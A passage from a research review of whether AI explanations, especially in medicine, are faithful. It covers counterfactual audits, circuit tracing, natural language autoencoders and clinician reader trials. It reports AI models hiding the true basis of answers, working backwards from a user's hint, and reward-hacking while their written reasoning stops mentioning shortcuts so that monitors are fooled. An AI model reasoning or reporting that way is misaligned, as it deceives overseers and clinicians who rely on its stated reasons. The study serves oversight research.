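The written reasoning of such a model is at best the last stage of what produced the answer, although Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that it is what produced the answer. Their test would not reveal that a ruler had led the clinic's model to write "irregular border", so an auditor also has to alter the input. Moll and colleagues, whose work Bhowal and Mahanta describe, did this with chest X-rays. They added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, then checked whether the reasoning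 mentioned it. The text cues shifted the explanations more than the visual ones did.

### Replacing the right answer

The widely reported *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is easy to mistake for a test of faithfulness. The researchers wanted to know whether models reason through a case or match it to familiar patterns. They replaced the correct option in each of 100 exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice for 68 of them. All six models became less accurate after the change, by up to 38%.

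This is evidence about how well the models reason, since a model that had worked out the diagnosis should notice that it was missing from the list. But the score depends only on the answers, and an explanation can be faithful or invented whether the answer is right or wrong. Grading the reasoning against a clinical rubric wouldn't test faithfulness either, because it also measures quality. Researchers could use the same questions to test faithfulness by looking for models that derive the missing diagnosis in writing and then choose something else without explaining why.

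### How far the audits reach

| Audit | Models | Text examined |
|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short explanations shown to the user |
| Xu and colleagues | 11 open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters; GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full reasoning for the open-weight models, answers only for the others |
| Bhowal and Mahanta | LLaVA-Med, MedGemma-4B | Reasoning about scans |
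| Linzmayer and Elhadad | GPT-5.4, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion parameters) | Responses from all three, and private reasoning from the last two |

None of these audits covers the strongest models now on sale. The closest model they tested is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave it 8,627 medical questions with one misleading sentence added, either a false clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare statement that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% after the bare statement, compared with 5% with no added sentence. The two open-weight models were easier to mislead, so newer and stronger models may well resist better, but GPT-5.4 was still misled far too often to be safe.

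On a subset of 1,153 questions, gpt-oss-120b chose the false option 1,401 times across the two kinds of misleading sentence. Its private reasoning failed to mention the sentence in only 29 of those cases (2%), but the response shown to the user failed to mention it in 863 (62%). GPT-5.4's response failed to mention it in 64% of such cases, and OpenAI doesn't release that model's private reasoning. These figures understate the omissions, because the judge counted a false claim as mentioned even if the model repeated it as its own knowledge.

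The difference also affects automatic checking. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a smaller language model to look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. With a list of warning signs, and a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers when it checked the private reasoning, but only 23% when it checked the responses. For GPT-5.4's responses, the figure was 19%. They drew up the list from the same data, so all three figures would probably be lower on new cases.

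A bare false statement from an authority such as a clinical guideline made GPT-5.4 choose the false option 71 points more often than it did without the statement. The same kind of statement from the patient raised the rate by only 4 points. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis copied from one official note to the next is therefore more worrying than a patient's mistaken belief. Doctors who see only the model's response will often get no warning that it relied on the wrong diagnosis.

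## Comparing an explanation with the computation inside the model

An auditor who changes the question and reads the answer can detect only the causes they thought to change. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead compare its explanation with the numbers it computes while producing the answer. Barez and colleagues consider this the only way to detect some shortcuts, because a written solution can be coherent even when the model reached the answer another way.

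### How circuit tracing works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the numbers a layer produces are its activations. They are hard to read one by one, because most of the model's units respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method called circuit tracing to get round this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Both teams worked at Anthropic, which makes the model. The method has three steps:

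1. Find features. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates part of the original with 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it.
2. Trace their influence. For one token of one answer, software estimates how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the output. The researchers remove weak links from the resulting attribution graph and group related features by hand.
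3. Intervene. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the answer had more than one cause.

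### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59, and the graph showed two paths to that answer. One estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same two paths as before.

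An experiment on a different task provides evidence for the last-digit path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which it could get by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A generator trained on dermatologists' notes has the same weakness, because it also learns to explain by imitation. Barez and colleagues classify this kind of explanation as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous in the addition example, because the model described a method it apparently hadn't used.

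### Working backwards from a hint

The model can't directly compute cos(23423). In one prompt, a user asked it to multiply this cosine by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but according to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working led to the new answer.

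The same method also identified faithful reasoning. When the task used the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, and the model reached the correct answer regardless of the hint.

A hint test would have shown that the answer followed the hint. The trace also shows that the model chose an intermediate figure to fit the hint. Checking the last step would not reveal this, because 0.8 × 5 is 4. A doctor who checked only the last step of a drug calculation could miss the same problem.

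The trace didn't show why the model used the hint. The researchers also had a clear expectation of what they would find, so we can't learn much from this case about how well the method would work without that expectation.

### An unstated diagnosis

In the medical case, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

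The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for the condition were active before the model answered. The patient's pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by her blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were active too. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

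So the computation partly resembled a doctor's differential diagnosis. The model then named preeclampsia as its reason for the question, so there is direct evidence that the main claim of this expert-style explanation was faithful.

The previous case was also a textbook one. Another patient had worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain, writing that it could indicate an acute heart problem. Features for that problem were active, but none of the patient's listed symptoms contributed much to them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was really weighing one diagnosis against another. They found that the model often used many rules of thumb at once, some less clinically sound than others.

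### What a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in these cases, the method captures only a small part of the computation. It takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from (its attention), and it can't interpret the part of the activations that the replacement model fails to reproduce. So if a graph of the clinic's language model contained no ruler, that would be weak evidence that the ruler had no effect.

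Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so even a replacement model that imitates the original well may work differently inside. Interventions reduce this problem because the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model. But they sometimes put the model in a state it would not normally be in, as a grey patch on a photograph does. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, for example, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal level.

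The work is also slow. Each graph covers a single token, and a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand it and longer to validate it. This is feasible for investigating a suspected fault, but not for explaining each patient's result.

### Putting internal states into words

A natural language autoencoder avoids most of this labour by describing an activation in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

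‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The usual score is one minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't reward text for being true, or even readable. The readable style comes from the start of training, when both copies learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a model reading a given passage must be "thinking about". A penalty then limits how far the verbalizer drifts from that style.

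The descriptions have helped find real discrepancies. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that figure, and attribution graphs supported this.

However, the descriptions contain many invented details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, discussed below, cites figures showing that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the theme of a text were right, but only 24% of its claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing any hypothesis by other means.

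### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. It doesn't show that the description is right about what the activation does. Suppose an activation in the clinic's language model represents the ruler and makes the answer "melanoma" more likely. A verbalizer might describe it in any of these ways:

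| Description | Identifies the activation | Correct about its role |
|---|---|---|
| "A ruler beside a mole, which the model treats as a sign of melanoma" | Yes | Yes |
| "A ruler beside a mole" | Yes | Makes no claim |
| "A ruler beside a mole, which the model uses to measure its diameter" | Yes | No |

If the words "a ruler beside a mole" are enough to recover the activation, all three descriptions could score about equally well. A dermatologist would probably find the last one most convincing, since the D in the ABCD rule stands for diameter. Painting out the ruler or suppressing the activation would show that that description is wrong, but the reconstruction score would not.

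A description of an activation can also be plausible without being faithful. The verbalizer, like the programs that write reasons for a finished diagnosis, is a second model whose style comes from texts that somebody else wrote. Unlike most of those programs, it receives the activation itself, but its fluent English is not evidence that it describes the activation correctly.

Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, support the criticism. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a published autoencoder and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction clearly worse. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction score evidently depended more on the gist of the text than on its details.

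*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another starting from deliberately false descriptions. The first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. The first was a weak baseline, since only 7.6% of its claims were plausible by the end of training. Both were trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents, so autoencoders trained on more documents may do better.

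*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better than the descriptions for determining what kind of activation it was.

No published reply to Šekrst and Geld seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had conceded much of the point in May. They wrote that their objective doesn't force descriptions to be faithful, and they checked their case studies by other methods. One of their experiments also partly answers the criticism. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-written poem and fed the resulting change in activation back into the model. The model's next line then rhymed with "mouse" about half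 the time. The description therefore captured something that affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they attribute the evidence to the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

The criticism matters most where nobody can check the description independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Their measure fell when they made the test prompts more realistic, as it should. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely responds to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same drop. They propose reporting what identifies an activation separately from claims about its role, and marking those claims as hypotheses until they are tested by intervention.

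Other researchers are trying to improve the descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) changed the training signal, which reduced the growth of unsupported details while keeping the descriptions just as useful for predicting behaviour. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how these models' activations differed from those of the original model revealed the word in most cases. Those descriptions correctly identified specific information in the activations, but they did not explain how the model uses it.

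### Clinical evidence

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) identified no clinical study that measures how far a model's internal reasoning differs from its stated reasoning. Their review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, was revised on 1 October and used a selective search. The preeclampsia case comes close, but it is one textbook example in a paper about language models in general.

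The closest clinical study so far, also from October, is *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026). It used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries to look for internal representations of 17 broad groups of disease, such as circulatory disorders, and found them in all 11 open-weight models examined. Strengthening the relevant representation led the Qwen models to make 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, which is evidence that the models use these representations.

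The study mainly tests diagnoses and clinicians' preferences, not whether the models' stated reasons match their internal ones. In a blinded comparison, the strength of the representations predicted which response clinicians preferred, and agreement was 76% where the strengths differed most. This suggests the representations track something clinicians value.

A direct comparison looks feasible with open-weight models. Linzmayer and Elhadad have collected hundreds of answers in which gpt-oss-120b followed a false sentence without mentioning it in its response. Researchers could trace how the sentence affected those answers, suppress the features involved, and check whether the clinical reasons in the response had any effect of their own.

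## Measuring what an explanation does to its readers

Engineers can run all the tests described so far without showing an explanation to anyone. To find out whether an explanation helps or misleads the dermatologist, they have to give it to people like her and count their mistakes, especially overreliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong.

### What a trial needs

The control group should get the same advice without the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The last increase was not statistically significant. If the trial had compared only the first and last conditions, the heat map would have seemed to add six percentage points.

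The trial also needs cases in which the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice and acknowledges this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes readers follow it more often also makes them more accurate, including a false explanation.

A good AI makes few mistakes, so an ordinary sample of cases may contain too few to study. If the AI is right 95% of the time and each reader sees 20 cases, readers will see one error on average. Researchers therefore usually add cases the AI got wrong, and then have to adjust the overall result to the error rate expected in practice. Readers who notice many errors may also become more suspicious than they would be at work.

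Researchers should report readers' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and separately from trust and confidence. Recording each reader's answer before showing the advice also helps distinguish readers who follow a wrong suggestion from those who would have made the same mistake anyway.

### How an average can hide overreliance

Suppose the clinic tests an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases. These invented results show the share of cases that readers get right:

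| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 95% (76 cases) | 30% (6 cases) | 82% |
| Without explanations | 90% (72 cases) | 55% (11 cases) | 83% |

The explanations prevent four mistakes when the AI is right but cause five when it is wrong, raising readers' mistakes on the 20 cases with wrong advice from 9 to 14. These effects nearly cancel out, so the last column shows almost no difference.

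The overall result also depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is a, the explanations change readers' accuracy by

5a − 25(1 − a) percentage points

This is zero when a is about 83%. The same explanations would appear to help by 2 points if the AI were right 90% of the time, and to harm by 7 points if it were right 60% of the time. A supplier could therefore get a favourable result by including more cases that are easy for the AI. The clinic should ask for the two separate rates and combine them using the classifier's accuracy on its own patients. It should also ask how many of the readers' mistakes were missed melanomas.

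A rise in a combined score can be misleading too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined measure of "appropriate reliance" rose, but as the paper notes, this does not show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

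### Lay people judging moles

The largest of these trials, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students using skin images. This is not the team that proposed the Chain-Decoupling Rate. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title, but the figures below are from the preprint. The figures for lay readers match those in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

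Each lay person judged whether 12 lesions were melanomas or ordinary moles, after a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a longer version of the ABCD checklist. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI's help:

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
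|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the predicted diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the advice.

The text still had the best overall result because only a sixth of the cases had wrong advice. Its average gain was about 7.7 points, or (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12. Compared with showing confidence alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the text would be the worse choice for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall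 accuracy between the formats, but the text's larger drop in accuracy after wrong advice was significant.

GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the text, but a separate classifier made the diagnosis. The prompt contained that diagnosis, right or wrong, and an instruction to explain the reason for it using the ABCDE rule. In one case, the classifier misclassified an atypical mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the lesion didn't match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

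Lay readers were also poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, text they rated poorly still improved lay readers' accuracy by about 12 points more than poorly rated heat maps did. In the medical forum test by Afolabi and colleagues, lay people's trust didn't match quality either.

### Whether doctors resist bad advice

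The physicians had a harder task. They saw a photograph without patient history and entered up to three possible diagnoses. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. This rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, and by 17.7 when they also saw text. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which covers the published article, Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, however, the gap between physicians who saw text and those who saw only the prediction and confidence could be due to chance.

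Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer would be more informative.

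The medical students are a better comparison for the physicians than the lay people are, because students and physicians did the same task. Xu and colleagues found that more of the students were "deferential", but their definition has a similar problem. It covers anyone who was right only on images where the AI was also right. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on any image. If she sees two images with wrong advice, she has a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both wrong and so counting as deferential. Students know less dermatology than physicians, so more of them would meet the definition even if they ignored the AI just as often.

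The order also seemed to matter. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and half saw the suggestion first. Among physicians who received text, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first, the largest increase for any format. But the 153 physicians were divided into eight groups of about 19, so the difference is about four doctors. The order made no clear difference to accuracy at the end of the trial.

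The text had one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it than without AI, even when the AI was wrong. For lay readers, however, the text made confidence a worse guide to whether they were right after wrong advice.

Experience also mattered in a study of insulin doses. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, found that an AI system with explanations made junior clinicians significantly more accurate but barely changed senior clinicians' accuracy. Both groups became more confident, so measuring confidence alone would have suggested that the system helped both.

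Expertise does not reliably protect people from an AI instructed to mislead them. In an October 2026 trial reported in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues found that 225 physicians made far more harmful decisions in their own field when the AI had such instructions, and that experience did not clearly protect them.

### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

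In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared text and heat maps more directly, in a trial with 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 scans, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with text, or with both. The suggestion was right for 70% of the scans. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The text generator had learned from explanations in radiologists' reports.

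The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the scans because, as in the invented example, effects in opposite directions cancelled out. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct about the scan. They divided the explanations at the middle rating and named the four combinations:

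| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | Revealing | Misleading |
| **AI right** | Confusing | Convincing |

Overreliance on text increased most in the "misleading" combination, where the AI's suggestion was wrong but the text was comparatively correct. People were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI in this case than without an explanation. For example, a text can accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. True details can make a wrong conclusion more convincing, so checking the facts in the text is not enough to protect a reader.

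In the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with text and heat maps together than with no explanation. In the other two combinations, showing both seemed to reduce accuracy by 3.9 points, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. A hospital can't show explanations only in the helpful cases, because it would first have to know when the AI was wrong.

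The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They liked text best on average and heat maps least, and thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They spent 42.8 seconds per scan with text, compared with 36.0 without an explanation, so the overreliance wasn't simply due to haste.

Interviewing doctors about what influenced them is no substitute for measuring their decisions, because they may not notice an explanation's effect. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared types of explanation for chest X-rays and found that the type affected physicians' diagnostic performance and trust even when they were unaware of it. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with a simulated AI assistant (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI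 Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*).

Even the format of an explanation can affect how accurately its readers make diagnoses. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 trial by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A differential diagnosis, which lists and compares the possible diseases, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors use that format themselves, so a developer who copied it to make the explanations sound more expert could have increased overreliance.

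### Tasks where text helps

Language-model text doesn't always make readers worse at spotting errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested it on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of ten questions in each set, and every condition had 20 participants. The table shows how often participants answered correctly with text or with the probability the AI gave to each option:

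| Added to the AI's answer | Puzzles, AI right | Puzzles, AI wrong | LSAT, AI right | LSAT, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw only the AI's answer were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Text explanations improved both figures and raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. An explanation that helps readers judge advice should improve accuracy in both cases.

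One likely reason is that the question and the explanation are both in words, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the passage. To check a sentence about a visual pattern, a reader has to translate it back into shapes. This difficulty may also explain why text about a mole misled lay people so easily, since a beginner can't readily tell whether a border is irregular enough to matter. But the LSAT and puzzle studies also differed in other ways, including how informative the AI's probabilities were. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

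The first version of the paper claimed that, on the puzzles, text substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. A revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports that the differences in recovery between formats were not statistically significant. In both studies, the first version gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so it may have reported the accuracy test twice. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is 13 correct answers out of 80 versus 30 out of 80, and some participants contributed more of those answers than others. This gap is a reason to run a larger trial, but it doesn't establish a "paradox".

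Cohen and colleagues have better evidence that an explanation can raise confidence without raising accuracy. In a separate puzzle study, 27 students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or text. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, stayed about the same after the AI's answer, at 3.61, and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

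People's trust is sometimes well placed. In the larger puzzle study and the LSAT study, people were most accurate with the type of added information they trusted most. In the chest X-ray trial, however, people liked text best but were least accurate with it when the AI was wrong. High ratings can accompany either high or low accuracy, so a buyer can't use them in place of accuracy.

### Persuasive text and unfaithful text

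Most of these trials can't show how much harm comes from an explanation being unfaithful, because they compare an explanation with no explanation and don't vary its faithfulness. In the dermatology trial, GPT-4V knew the classifier's diagnosis but not how the classifier had reached it. No group saw a text that someone had checked against the classifier, so the 21-point loss is the effect of persuasive text attached to wrong advice. Faithful text with the same tone might have done as much damage. Kayser and colleagues state that their ratings of correctness do not measure faithfulness. The reader studies of the dermatologist-like melanoma system have the same limitation, because they compared its explanations with no explanation.

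Some researchers have varied related properties:

- **Persuasiveness.** *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used different prompts to produce neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations, and compared them with a prediction alone. This separates the effect of tone from the effect of having an explanation at all.
- **Honesty.** In a randomised trial described by the MIT Media Lab, deceptive explanations from a language model could persuade people more than accurate ones. Deceptive text is false about the world, so this isn't a test of faithfulness.
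- **Shuffled reasons.** In a small side test, He and colleagues kept the AI's insulin advice the same but shuffled the explanations. This comes closer to varying faithfulness, but the shuffled reasons were also less plausible, so the test can't separate the two.

Even the unshuffled explanations may not have been faithful to the model. He and colleagues built medical rules into the method that computes the explanations, but did not change the model that recommends the dose. The rules made the explanations agree better with what doctors expect, whether or not the model itself did.

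Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, with heat maps that could have revealed the bias. The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased advice, and even a faithful explanation is of little use to readers who don't recognise the evidence of a flaw in it.

The clinic's engineers could test faithfulness more directly by painting out the ruler in each photograph, then separately smoothing the border, to see what the score depends on. The explanation "irregular border" would be faithful for some photographs and not for others. The dermatologist reads the same words either way, so her reaction to a single explanation can't depend on whether it is faithful. Faithfulness can help her only by changing which explanations she reads from case to case.

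The trial should therefore compare two ways of producing explanations across many photographs. One group of dermatologists would receive reasons that match the engineers' tests, such as "the score falls to 0.30 without the ruler". Another would always receive reasons from the ABCD rule, in sentences of the same length and tone. A control group would see only the scores. The researchers would count how many wrong scores each group rejected and how many right ones it accepted, then check whether any of the dermatologists had worked out that rulers raise the score.

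A dermatologist might reject a score simply because "ruler" is a strange reason for diagnosing melanoma. To test this, the researchers could add another group that reads equally strange but false reasons, such as a hair in the corner of the photograph, on the same cases where the first group reads about the ruler. If both groups reject the same number of wrong scores, the strangeness of the reasons is enough to explain the benefit.

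## Correcting an explanation that fails

When tests show that an explanation is unfaithful, engineers can change the model so that the explanation becomes true, change how the model learns to explain, or show the reader something other than an explanation.

The remedy depends partly on how the explanation fails. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought actively misleading if the model followed a hint but gave other reasons. If the model wrote a wrong step and corrected it without saying so, they consider the text partly useful, because the answer is still right. If the model used an unstated shortcut, as Claude did when adding 36 and 59, they would still use the text after validating it. If the ruler produced the score, "irregular border" is misleading, so the clinic can't leave that explanation as it is.

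Changing the model makes most sense when the explanation hid a fault in it. The clinic's engineers could crop the rulers out of the training photographs and retrain the classifier. If painting out a ruler then barely changes the score, but smoothing the border lowers it a lot, "irregular border" has become a fair explanation without anyone editing it. A more drastic option is to rebuild the classifier as a concept model. But a hospital that buys its model from a supplier usually can't retrain it, and some models work well and need only better explanations.

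### Rewarding reasoning for how it reads

An obvious way to improve written reasoning is to penalise the bad parts during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident. A penalty for shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model took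 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, for example, the number it didn't mention rose from roughly 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. So the penalty probably caused the drop, although this is only one comparison between small runs. This is plausible because a model that takes a shortcut can keep the whole reward by not writing about it.

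Reasoning can become misleading even when nobody grades it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models learned to take shortcuts during training. When the training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour, they still took shortcuts but wrote reasoning about solving the task properly. One possible reason is that the original model normally wrote about solving tasks properly, so the penalty favoured keeping that text even after the behaviour changed.

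### Grading medical reasoning against clinicians

Rewarding a medical model for reasoning like a clinician could have the same effect. Suppose the clinic's engineers reward their language model when its reasoning resembles dermatologists' notes, which never mention rulers. The model can raise its reward just as much by no longer mentioning the ruler as by no longer relying on it.

This is an inference from Google's run, which penalised mentions of shortcuts rather than departures from an expert's style. No published study appears to have measured a medical model's faithfulness before and after training it to reason like clinicians, but there is some indirect evidence.

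One concern with *Fleming-R1* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is that the medical model learned from reasoning written to reach a known answer. A larger model received medical questions with their correct answers and wrote the reasoning that connected them. In the next stage, Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and the required format, to avoid giving the model other ways to inflate its score. That was sensible and avoids the pressure in Google's run, but neither stage rewards the model for describing what produced its answer.

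Buyers also have to check what "faithful" means. *Clinical-R1* (2025) reports gains in "medical faithfulness", which covers whether the reasoning cites evidence from the case, rejects wrong diagnoses and avoids unsupported statements. These are good qualities in a medical argument, but a model can learn to cite more of the patient's findings without using more of them to reach its answer. Jiang and colleagues likewise treat faithfulness as separate from completeness and correctness.

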